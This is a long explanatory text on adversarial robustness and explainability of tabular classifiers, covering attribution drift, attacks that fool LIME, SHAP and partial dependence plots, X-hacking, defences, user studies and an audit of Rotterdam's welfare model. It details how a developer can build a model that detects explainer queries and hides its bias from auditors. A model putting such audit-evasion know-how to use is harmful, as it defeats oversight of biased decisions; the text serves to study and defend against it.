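In the loan model, the records (61, 12, 3) and (50, 11, 4) both score 0.1, so the lender refuses both. Each scores one point more than the successful applicant (40, 24, 2), who scores −0.9. For the first record, the whole difference comes from utilisation. For the second, 0.8 comes from months in the job and 0.2 from enquiries. Both explanations are right, but someone who could turn one record into the other would change the reasons for the refusal without changing the score, and could lead an analyst to examine the wrong columns.

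Rajhans and Khawarey measure this attribution drift on 256 test records per model. For each column i and budget ε, they average the absolute change in the SHAP value:

Δφᵢ(ε) = average of |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|.

D(ε) is the mean of these drifts over all columns. The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) compares the drift at each budget with the drift at the largest one:

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max.

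If drift grows in a straight line, the ratio rises evenly from 0 to 1, so its average and ESI are both 0.5. If drift reaches its full size at once and stays there, the average is close to 1 and ESI is close to 0. The calculation uses ten evenly spaced budgets, including zero, and joins the points with straight lines, so a curve that never falls can't have an ESI below 0.056.

For the loan applicant at (62, 11, 4), suppose an attack lowers U and raises M as far as the budget allows:

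| Budget (standard deviations) | Columns past a threshold | Total drift | Share of final drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.04 | None | 0 | 0% |
| 0.04 to 0.1 | M | 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | M and U | 1.8 | 100% |

The share averages 75 per cent over the whole range, so ESI is 0.25. Multiplying every leaf value by ten would make the drift ten times as large without changing ESI or any of the lender's decisions. Dividing by the final drift cancels out its size, so the index measures only how early the drift happens.

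### What the drift measurements show

Rajhans and Khawarey also draw heatmaps, with a row for each budget, a column for each feature and darker colours for more drift. The heatmaps show where the drift occurs, which a single index can't. On the phishing data, the drift is concentrated in features of the web address that take a wide range of values. On NF-ToN-IoT, it builds up more in the byte and packet counts than in the protocol codes.

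*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, includes a heatmap for a small neural network. The paper reports that the columns with the steepest gradients also drift the most, but the columns it names don't support this well. Insecure forms, the number of dashes and mismatched domain names stand out for their gradients, while two measures of external links and resources stand out for drift.

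For tree ensembles, the ESI values are:

| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | **0.287** | **0.111** | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | **0.093** | **0.176** |

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile, and that even an attack too weak to reverse its decisions can mislead an analyst. The second point is plausible, since attributions can change without the decision reversing, but a low ESI doesn't establish it. XGBoost's ESI of 0.056 on HIKARI-2021 is the lowest value the grid allows. It means the drift had already reached its full size at the first nonzero budget, but that full size could be trivial.

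The ranking is also uncertain. Over five random seeds, the forest's lead under ZOO on the phishing data averaged 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.087, and the forest led in four of the five runs. It led in all five runs on UNSW-NB15, four on HIKARI-2021 and three on NF-ToN-IoT, where its average lead of 0.025 was much smaller than the variation between runs.

Under Square Attack, the ranking reverses on HIKARI-2021. XGBoost's drift started at 63 per cent of its final size and grew gradually, while the forest's started at 86 per cent. Rajhans and Khawarey call the reversal an artefact of dividing by the final drift. But they calculate every ESI value that way, including those that favour the forest, so it makes little sense to treat those values as facts about the models and dismiss the reversal.

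The raw drifts can't be compared directly because their units differ. XGBoost's attributions here are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), while the forest's are in probabilities. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the probability and 2.2 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds.

On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's average drift per column was about ten times the forest's. Near a probability of 0.9, a small change is 11 times as large in log-odds as in probability, so measuring XGBoost's drift in log-odds and the forest's in probability could by itself account for the gap. The same difference in units could explain why XGBoost's heatmap is darker on the phishing data. A fair comparison would explain the predicted probability of both models and report the drift in probability next to ESI.

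### How LIME invents records

LIME is an older and still widely used method that explains one decision by fitting a simple model around it:

1. Create many new records by adding random noise to the original.
2. Ask the model to score each one.
3. Fit a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to records close to the original.
4. Report the linear model's weights as the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

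Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g),

where f is the model under study, the sum covers the invented records x′, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty for using many columns. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, solves the same kind of problem with weights that produce Shapley values. It invents records by replacing some of the original's values with background values.

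A straight line describes a threshold poorly. Adding noise of one standard deviation to the loan applicant's record puts most utilisation values between 42 and 82. If all the invented records count equally, the fitted line predicts that lowering utilisation from 62 to 60 reduces the score by about 0.05, but the real drop is 1.0.

### A model that recognises the explainer

Invented records also let a dishonest developer hide how a model treats real ones, because the two often look very different. Suppose the loan table also lists the applicant's balance of 3,100 and limit of 5,000. If SHAP replaces the utilisation of 62 with 40 from another record, the three values contradict each other. A developer could program the model to detect such records by dividing the balance by the limit, and to make fair predictions for them.

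Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this weakness into a general attack. They assume that a regulator can query the model but not read its code. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Take a biased model f and a harmless model ψ that uses only a "foil", a column unrelated to the forbidden one.
2. Collect real records and make altered copies of them the way LIME or SHAP would.
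3. Train a detector, here a random forest of 100 trees, to tell the real records from the copies.
4. Release a combined model that returns f(x) if the detector classes x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real people get the biased decision, while the explainer mostly receives the harmless one. Slack and colleagues made the classifier f as biased as possible. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, f labelled African-American defendants high risk and everyone else low risk. On the German credit data, with 1,000 applicants, f used only gender. On a third dataset, of 1,994 US communities, it used only the share of the population that was white.

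| Dataset | LIME: foil ranked first | SHAP: forbidden column not first | SHAP, with two foils | Agreement with f on real records, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | n/a | 80% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |

In one COMPAS example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 after it, while the foil's weight went from 0 to 0.42. The model designed to evade LIME agreed with f on every held-out record. The attack worked less well against SHAP, partly because SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the background average, which tends to spread credit over several columns.

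Deceiving SHAP also required the developer to give up some of the bias. On the communities data, the combined model disagreed with f on a quarter of real records. Slack and colleagues understate this by calling it "slightly less effective".

The attack's success depends on how accurate the detector is. On COMPAS, the attack hid race from LIME once the detector's F1 score, which combines missed copies and false alarms, passed about 0.8. It began to affect SHAP's attributions at about 0.45, but hiding race from SHAP completely took a very accurate detector. An auditor with the model file has a better chance of finding the attack because the file contains the switch.

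### Repairs

One possible repair is to detect the switch. Carmichael and Scheirer do this in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) with conditional anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that are unusual for the input that produced them. One of their algorithms flags a deceptive model, and another improves the explanation during the deception. They found SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's invented records are more realistic. The defence needs many queries to the model and a supply of real records, which can be expensive. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

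Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid invented records altogether. Their method, RoT, uses only decisions that the model has already made on real records. It looks for one function fⱼ per column and a constant G such that

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)),

where C(x) is the model's decision and F converts the total to a probability. The sum must give a reasonable estimate whichever columns it includes, so the program leaves out columns at random while fitting. The attribution fⱼ(xⱼ) then shows how much learning that one value should change a guess about the decision.

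Rawal and colleagues repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues in ten experiments on criminal-justice and credit data. RoT ranked the forbidden column first for more than 89 per cent of records in every experiment, and for every record in six of them. LIME and SHAP ranked it first for at most 5 per cent of records, with one exception. RoT succeeds because it uses only real records, and the combined model behaves like f on most of them. The result doesn't cover other tricks, such as a developer handing over a biased selection of decisions.

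RoT also differs from SHAP in that it measures whether a column helps to predict the decision, even if the model doesn't use that column. Among the ten loan applicants, the lender refuses both people under 25 and two of the eight others. Learning that someone is under 25 raises the estimated chance of refusal from 40 to 100 per cent, so RoT can give age a large attribution even though the model never reads it. This is useful for finding unequal outcomes, but it doesn't show how they arise.

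A column the model uses can also get an attribution of zero. The earlier fraud model flags a payment when either the card or the customer's phone is abroad, but not both. If each is abroad half the time, independently of the other, knowing where one is leaves the chance of a flag at 50 per cent. The best sum then gives both columns an attribution of zero, even though the model uses only those columns. A developer could use a combination like this to hide a forbidden column from RoT.

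In another test, Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age no longer correlated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still assigned age some importance, while RoT assigned it almost none. The researchers count this in RoT's favour, and RoT's result is better for someone studying diabetes. But SHAP's result may be the right one for an auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to age at all.

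### Bending a partial dependence plot

Partial dependence plots have the same weakness, because a program draws them by setting one column to the same value in every record, however badly it fits the rest. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the original model f with

a(x) = (1 − c(x)) f(x) + c(x) g(x).

Here c is a classifier that separates ordinary records from the unlikely ones that the plot creates, and g returns whatever output gives the plot the desired shape. The aim is to keep the original model's accuracy on ordinary records.

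Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, instead tamper with the data used to compute the plot. They use a gradient method and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm works for any kind of model because it mixes and mutates candidate datasets.

A small change in the data can change the plot. In the loan model, utilisation above 50 per cent adds 0.4 only for people with more than 3 enquiries. Three of the ten applicants have that many, so the plot for utilisation rises by 0.12 at 50 per cent. If an analyst leaves those three out, the rise disappears, although the model is the same.

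### Choosing a convenient model

A developer can get the desired explanation without tampering with anything, by choosing which features the model uses. A lender that doesn't want to cite utilisation can train its model on the balance and the limit instead. The decisions could be exactly the same, but utilisation would have an attribution of zero because it isn't an input to the model.

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report one that gives a significant result. An X-hacker searches for a model that is accurate enough to defend and also gives the explanation they want. Software that builds and compares models automatically makes this search easy.

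Sharma and colleagues tested this on 23 tables. They trained a random forest with default settings on each, noted the column with the largest average SHAP value, and ran an automatic search for an hour. They then looked for models that were more accurate than the forest but in which that column ranked outside the top three. For about a third of the tables, they found none. For a similar share, the column ranked outside the top three in nearly every more accurate model.

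When nearly every better model gives a different explanation from the forest's, the forest's explanation is the unusual one. An analyst who reported only the default model would then unintentionally mislead readers.

A second program searched for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP value. It found one for 15 of the 23 tables within an hour, and for 14 of them in under six minutes. The search took 2 minutes 17 seconds on the credit-approval data and about 55 minutes on the German credit data. In a longer test on the top four columns of each table, it found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 columns within 12 hours. The direction of an effect can also change. On a heart-disease table, some of the more accurate models reversed the relation between height and its SHAP value.

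In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could shift credit between columns carrying the same information without losing accuracy, but not away from a column whose information appeared nowhere else. They estimated each model's SHAP values from only 100 test records and 50 background records, so some changes in rank between closely matched columns may be noise. They report no case of X-hacking in practice.

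Auditors face the same choice when they can't query the system they are studying. Rawal and colleagues repeated The Markup's audit of Amazon's product rankings, for which the news outlet had trained a substitute model on listings collected from the site. Five candidate substitutes were between 69 and 72 per cent accurate, and SHAP's ranking of the columns depended on which one was used. Amazon could therefore blame an unwelcome finding on the auditor's choice of model. The substitutes may also be poor copies, given their low accuracy.

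RoT, fitted directly to the listings, ranked "brand is Amazon" first and also picked out "sold by Amazon", which the analysis of the substitutes had missed. RoT is still an approximation, but using it avoids explaining one approximation with another.

### Detecting attacks from SHAP values

If attacks disturb attributions, the disturbance might reveal the attacks. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tested this on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They calculated SHAP values for the units in a neural network's second-to-last layer, separately for each of ten classes, which gave 640 numbers per image for CIFAR-10 and 1,280 for MNIST. They then trained a second network to tell normal images from attacked ones using only these numbers.

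The detector gave a random attacked image a higher score than a random normal one about 97 per cent of the time. It did equally well on a type of attack left out of its training data, which suggests that it learned something the attacks have in common.

This result is difficult to transfer to tables. A tree ensemble has no second-to-last layer, so the detector would have to use the columns' own SHAP values. Itzhakev and colleagues tried a range check on those values and got erratic results. A detector that sees only the record also can't tell an honest applicant from a liar who submits an identical record.

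Attacks are also rarer in practice than in the test, where nearly half the images were adversarial. If one record in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal records, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every real attack, even if it catches them all.

Fidel and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade the detector. They note that such attacks would be hard to build because the SHAP calculation has no usable gradient. But that stops only attacks that need gradients. Tree ensembles also lack usable gradients, and they have been attacked by other methods. An attacker with a copy of the detector could try random changes and keep those that lower the detector's score.

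### Checks to run before relying on an attribution

The easiest check is to repeat the calculation with other background records. For the loan applicant, enquiries have an attribution of 0.4 with (40, 24, 2) as the background and 0 with (55, 30, 5). A lender that wanted to play down enquiries could choose the second record. Comparing results across several backgrounds shows how much the ranking depends on this choice, but it doesn't expose a deceptive model. Slack and colleagues built their attack for a background of 10 cluster centres, and it worked equally well with 5 or 15 and even better with a background of all zeros.

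The same approach works for the model. Sharma and colleagues suggest training many reasonable models on the same data and plotting a histogram of the attribution in question. A reported value far in the tail deserves an explanation. It doesn't prove X-hacking, because the auditor's models may not resemble those an expert in the field would build.

A second explanation method can expose a deceptive model. Models that Slack and colleagues built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP, while those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Disagreement between methods is a reason to look further, although methods can also disagree about models that aren't deceptive. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a developer could train the detector on the invented records from both methods.

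A deletion test checks whether the columns with large attributions really affect the score. Reset each column to its background value in turn and score the record again:

| Column reset to its value in (40, 24, 2) | Attribution | New score | Drop from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| M | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The drops put the columns in the same order as the attributions, so this explanation passes the test. The drops add up to 2.8 and the attributions to 2.4, because resetting either U or Q removes the full 0.4 that they contribute jointly. When many columns overlap like this, resetting them in groups is more informative. The test can't catch a model like the one Slack and colleagues built, though, because each reset creates another artificial record that the model's detector may recognise.

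Direct queries are the best check for that kind of deception. The auditor submits pairs of complete, valid records that differ only in the column of interest and any columns that depend on it, then compares the decisions. Such pairs are harder for a detector to recognise than records full of random noise or cluster averages.

A table of the model's decisions on real people, split by group, is an even simpler check. In the LIME experiment on COMPAS, a two-row table would have exposed the bias that LIME missed, because the model labelled every African-American defendant in the test set high risk and everyone else low risk.

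## What user studies show about these displays

An explanation can be accurate and still fail because its reader misunderstands it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between how a person expects a system to behave and how it actually behaves. Researchers can test for that match by asking questions with known answers. The loan model supplies examples of four useful tasks:

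| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what reverses a decision | Would the applicant at (62, 11, 4) get the loan by lowering U to 60 and changing nothing else? | No, the score would be 0.5 |
| Find the weak column or group | Which threshold do attacks within 0.3 standard deviations cross most often, and for whom? | 12 months in the job, for applicants under 25 |
| Spot an impossible record | What is wrong with a balance of 3,100, a limit of 5,000 and a utilisation of 60? | The utilisation should be 62 |
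| Choose a repair | Is it better to verify utilisation or job start dates? | Start dates, which stops both reversals within that budget instead of one |

Whether people like a display or feel confident using it is a separate matter, and many evaluations measure little else.

### Tools built to display attacks

AdvEx, TA3 and the poisoning system by Ma and colleagues all display attacks, but only AdvEx was published with a test of what its users learned. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) introduces AdvEx, which is designed to teach beginners about evasion attacks on image classifiers. It has bar charts of accuracy before and after an attack, a slider for the size of the changes, scatterplots of how two models represent the images, and a step-by-step explanation of how the attack alters one image.

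Twelve people from a local university took part, all with some experience of machine learning but almost none of attacks. They answered nine quiz questions, followed a five-minute tutorial and had up to 30 minutes to explore images altered by FGSM. The final quiz repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones. Four of the original nine covered basic machine learning, and You and colleagues excluded two people who got fewer than half of those four right on the first quiz.

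The other ten participants raised their average on questions about attacks from 50 to 93 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers five questions and the second covers those five and ten new ones. An average of 93 per cent is 14 correct answers out of 15, so even if everyone got all ten new questions right, their average on the original five rose from 50 to at least 80 per cent. Across all nine repeated questions, the average gain was about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the individual gains, which is very large.

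The participants clearly learned something, but without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of that was due to the charts. You et al. argue that no existing tool is similar enough to AdvEx for a fair comparison, and that AdvEx is meant to supplement ordinary teaching. But a second group could have read the text in AdvEx without seeing the charts. The first quiz also gave participants an idea of what to look for. The quiz tested knowledge of attacks, so a good score doesn't show that someone could find a weak column in a loan model.

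Participants gave AdvEx a median rating of 6 out of 7 for learning, engagement and enjoyment. Seven experts, six of them with teaching experience, also tried it with FGSM and ZOO on four networks and praised it. Two of them had earlier helped set its design goals. The experts sometimes found it hard to tell images the model had misclassified before the attack from those it misclassified because of the attack. A scatterplot of loan applicants coloured by the new decision would have the same problem, but a table of decisions before and after the attack avoids it.

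Ma and colleagues interviewed four experts, one of whom was already their collaborator, together for about an hour and a half. They asked for opinions, such as whether the system fitted the experts' daily work and which views were confusing. The experts liked the system, but during the first hour the researchers often had to repeat what the views meant. The researchers did not measure whether the experts could complete a task correctly.

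Jin and Chen evaluated TA3 on image classifiers they had trained, without a user study. In one test, they attacked 100 images from each class and drew a row of coloured cells for each class, with darker cells where more attacks succeeded. The rows differed noticeably between classes, both for handwritten digits and for clothing. The chart therefore contains the information needed to find a weak class, but we don't know whether a tester would find it or choose a better repair as a result.

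### Visible weights and unusual records

The strongest controlled evidence on tables comes from four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked them to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of those facts or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't.

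The most revealing test case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. A participant who noticed the unusual combination should have estimated a much lower price.

The table gives approximate effect sizes, calculated from the published test statistics. Each is a difference between groups, measured in standard deviations across people.

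| Task | Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment, with lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's price | Two visible weights against the other versions | 0.9 better | 1.0 better |
| Follow the model on ordinary apartments | Two visible weights against eight hidden ones | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Correct the model on the three-bathroom apartment | Visible weights against hidden ones | **0.2 worse** | **0.3 worse** |

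When people estimated apartment prices with a model's help, those who saw a simple model's weights were much better at predicting its output. But people who saw weights, whether the model was simple or not, were worse at noticing when it was wrong. On ordinary apartments, people would have made better estimates by following the model more closely, since its prices were more accurate than their own.

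People's confidence in the model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were more confident in the model than people with eight hidden weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its price predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence didn't reappear reliably in the second experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to take in, and that people were anchoring, or staying close to a number already on the screen. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's price before giving their own, and those who could see the weights guessed the inflated price more accurately.

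In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. Seeing the model's weights no longer made them noticeably worse at correcting its mistakes. This suggests asking a loan officer to judge an application before showing them the model's explanation, but the evidence is indirect because people weren't randomly assigned to work with or without this first step.

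The fourth experiment randomly assigned some people to see a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved their estimates away from the model's inflated prices by about 0.3 standard deviations. Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights again corrected its prices less than those who could not. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations for the three-bathroom apartment and slightly smaller for an even stranger one of 350 square feet. With the warning, the difference vanished for the first apartment but was still about 0.16 for the second. That is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, but too uncertain to show that the warning solved the problem.

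A similar warning could alert a loan officer when the stated utilisation doesn't match the balance and limit. But the apartment warnings were always right because the researchers knew which records were odd. A real detector would raise false alarms, and people might learn to ignore it. The warning also wouldn't help with (60, 12, 4) when the balance really is 3,000, because that record is consistent.

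Transparency did help the researchers themselves find a weakness. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design the odd apartments. This fits a distinction between developers, who look for a model's weak points, and people who handle one case at a time, though it isn't a controlled result.

### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models. The study compared SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with plots of a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up one curve per column, so a reader can see the whole model by looking at its curves.

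First, they watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicts income from census data. Six used the GAM and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted four faults in the data:

| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
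| Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

Together, the participants caught 11 of a possible 44 (25 per cent), even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. They did better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified records were too few to show how to improve the model. Their average confidence in understanding the plots was 5.6 out of 7.

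The first fault made the model's predictions spike at age 38. An attacker would look for this kind of feature, since changing someone's age to 38 would raise their predicted income. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another struggled to compare the bars in a force plot and asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?"

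Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Compared with those who saw SHAP plots, those who saw the GAM plots answered more factual questions correctly, were more confident that they understood, and reported less mental effort. These results favour the GAM, but the two groups were looking at different models, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the displays.

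About half the participants saw plots with the column names rearranged, so that the least important columns appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. The reported test implies a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations if it covers all 197 people, or about 1 if it covers only the hundred or so that its degrees of freedom suggest. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model closer to ready than not.

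Few people understood the scores in the plots. For plots of a single record, 5.6 per cent described the score axis accurately, another 16.4 per cent were partly right, and 54.6 per cent didn't understand it at all. Some mistook the scores for the model's predictions. A reader who made that mistake with (60, 12, 4), whose bars both point towards refusal, could think the lender had refused the loan.

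Confidence tracked accuracy more closely here than in the apartment experiments. People who felt they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49, so differences in confidence accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. More experienced people read the plots better. They were also less inclined to find the explanations and the model reasonable, but these two correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call them strong.

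### Which tasks each display has supported

| Display | People | Supported task | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a two-column linear model | Lay people | Predicting the model's output | Noticing its mistakes, which visible weights made harder |
| Warning about an unusual record | Lay people | Correcting the model's price | Use with a detector that makes mistakes |
| GAM curves | Data scientists | Reading values from the plots | Reliably finding faults in the data |
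| SHAP plots | Data scientists | Finding some planted faults | Doing so more often than without the plots |
| AdvEx's charts with text | University students and others new to attacks | Answering questions about image attacks | Any benefit over the text alone |
| Ma and colleagues' poisoning views | Four experts | None measured | All four tasks |
| TA3's tree and class charts | No user test | None measured | All four tasks |

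None of these studies tested a change table or a score map on adversarial records, and none measured whether people chose a better repair. Their participants were lay people, students, data scientists and researchers, so the results may not apply to fraud analysts, credit officers or auditors.

### An experiment on the same adversarial records

A fair comparison would recruit credit analysts and show them invented applications, which avoids using anyone's private data. Every screen would contain the original and altered records, including the balance and limit, and the model's decision on each. There would be four versions of the screen:

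1. The values alone.
2. A change table, which adds the size of each change in standard deviations.
3. A SHAP plot of the change in score, with the original record as the reference.
4. A score map of the two changed columns, with both records marked.

Each analyst would use all four versions in rotating order, with 12 applications for each. Analysts would get a new small model each time, so they could not reuse thresholds they had already learned. Each application would appear in every version, but to different analysts, so that no version had easier applications than the others. In a quarter of the applications, the altered utilisation would contradict the balance and limit. In half, one of the two changes would be unnecessary.

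For each application, the analyst would say whether anything is wrong with the altered record and whether undoing one named change would restore the original decision. After each set of 12 applications, the analyst would name the threshold that the attacks crossed most often and choose one of three repairs. To score the repairs, the researchers would apply each one, run the attack again and count the decisions it still reverses. The researchers would also ask about confidence after each answer and preference at the end, and report both separately from accuracy.

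The score map should do best on the question about undoing a change. For (60, 12, 4), the analyst can see a refusal in the box for 60 per cent and 11 months. With the SHAP plot, they have to reverse the bar for months, which gives −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. This works here, but it can give the wrong score when columns act jointly. The change table doesn't show any score between the two records. Limiting the test to two changed columns also favours the map.

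It is harder to predict who would spot the impossible records. The plot and the map don't reveal the contradiction, and they could distract analysts from the balance and limit, as visible weights seemed to distract people from the bathrooms. The values-only screen tests whether analysts would do better with neither display.

At 45 seconds per application, the main task would take 36 minutes. With 80 analysts, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two versions, after correcting for the six comparisons. The standard deviation is that of each analyst's difference in accuracy between the two versions. Several lenders might have to cooperate to recruit that many analysts. Researchers could test the questions on students first, but students couldn't replace the analysts, because experience affected how well people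 read the plots in Kaur and colleagues' survey.

In the same experiment, half the analysts could judge the record before seeing the display. But with 40 people in each half, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and showing the weights reduced corrections by less than 0.4 standard deviations in the apartment experiments. Testing for an effect of 0.35 would take about 130 people per group, which is probably practical only with participants recruited online.

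## Auditing a high-stakes risk model

An auditor tests a risk model by changing records under agreed rules, measuring which decisions reverse, and working out how the organisation should respond. The best-documented public case comes from the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the benefit rules. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and analysed it. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) summarises their work.

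The model was a gradient boosting machine with 500 trees of up to nine tests each. It used 315 columns, including age, gender, neighbourhood and language skills. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), republished by the Pulitzer Center, counts 54 columns that came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. The comment field recorded only whether a caseworker had written anything, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

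This was a sensitivity audit, not a security attack. The journalists changed attributes such as gender to see how the score moved, and didn't look for changes that a fraudster could use to escape notice. The steps are much the same for both kinds of audit:

| Step | Choice to make | Evidence to keep | Sign that something went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision and the harms | Which mistakes matter, and to whom | The cut-off, and what happens to people on each side of it | Managers and caseworkers describe the consequences differently |
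| 2. Obtain access | Model file, scores or decisions alone | The model's version and a set of archived scores | The copy doesn't reproduce the archived scores |
| 3. Agree the rules for changes | Columns, directions, ranges and budget | Each rule, with a reason and a named expert | Many real records break the rules |
| 4. Run several attacks | At least one suited to the model | Settings, random seeds, running times and failures | A weak attack reverses a decision that an exact search had certified |
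| 5. Check validity | Reject invalid records or repair them | Rejections counted by rule | Experts reject most of the records that passed |
| 6. Chart results by group | The groups, and how many records to attack in each | Counts as well as percentages | A striking result disappears in a fresh sample |
| 7. Test the explanations | The record or population to compare with | Attributions under several choices | Predictions based on the explanation fail |
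| 8. Repair and retest | Change the checks, the data or the model | The same search before and after, with accuracy | The weakness moves to another column or group |

### The decision and its harms

A wrong refusal denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they can't pay. An auditor looking for fraud should look for small changes to the data that turn refusals into approvals, but one looking for harm to honest people must also look for changes that turn approvals into refusals. For example, an applicant at (60, 12, 4) gets the loan, but if the credit bureau reports utilisation one point too high, the score rises from −0.3 to 0.7 and the lender refuses.

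Lighthouse Reports and the city of Rotterdam disagree about what the city's model was used to decide. Lighthouse Reports describes referrals that led to document checks or to home visits, in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), a letter answering a councillor's questions, the city says the algorithm helped select people only for a "re-examination", a periodic interview with an income adviser. It says fraud investigations always began with a specific tip or signal and never used an algorithm.

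Both accounts could be true if an interview sometimes produced the signal that started an investigation. An auditor could settle the question by following a sample of selected people through the case files.

The city's evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. Checks on randomly chosen recipients had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of cases. If "50 per cent better" means one and a half times that rate, checks would have found a breach for about 32 of every 100 people the model selected and nothing for the other 68.

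### What access allows an auditor to claim

Over two years, the journalists filed more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam shared its code. It also supplied the list of columns, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists, and released the model file when faced with possible court action. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included them in the source code of a web page of charts. The journalists moved the data to a secure location, used them for the analysis and planned to delete them after publication.

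They never received the outcome of each person's investigation, so they could measure whom the model flagged, but not whether it was right more often for some groups than for others.

*Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news outlet ProPublica, compared predictions from the COMPAS reoffending score with outcomes. According to Lighthouse Reports' summary, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk, and among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to be labelled low-risk. An auditor with full access to a model's trees would still need outcome data to calculate these figures.

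A bank's own auditor should begin by scoring a batch of old applications and comparing the results with the archived scores. If they differ, the auditor has the wrong version of the model or has missed a step in preparing the data. Versions matter because organisations retrain their models. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions shared only 70 per cent of their columns. The published results describe the later version.

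### Agreeing the rules

The journalists used the city's source code and data to work out more than 130 rules linking columns. For instance, a person marked as a parent must have at least one child, so the journalists changed both columns together. They also changed the nine one-hot columns for district as a set.

For columns with many possible values, they tested only a few, such as 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days for time at the current address. They chose exact values over ranges because a range could contain a threshold and mix people on both sides of it. This is sensible, but widely spaced values can still miss a rise and fall between them, and they don't locate a threshold. On the loan model, testing 1, 10 and 100 months would show that time in the job matters, but not that the threshold is at 12. An auditor can read that threshold from the trees.

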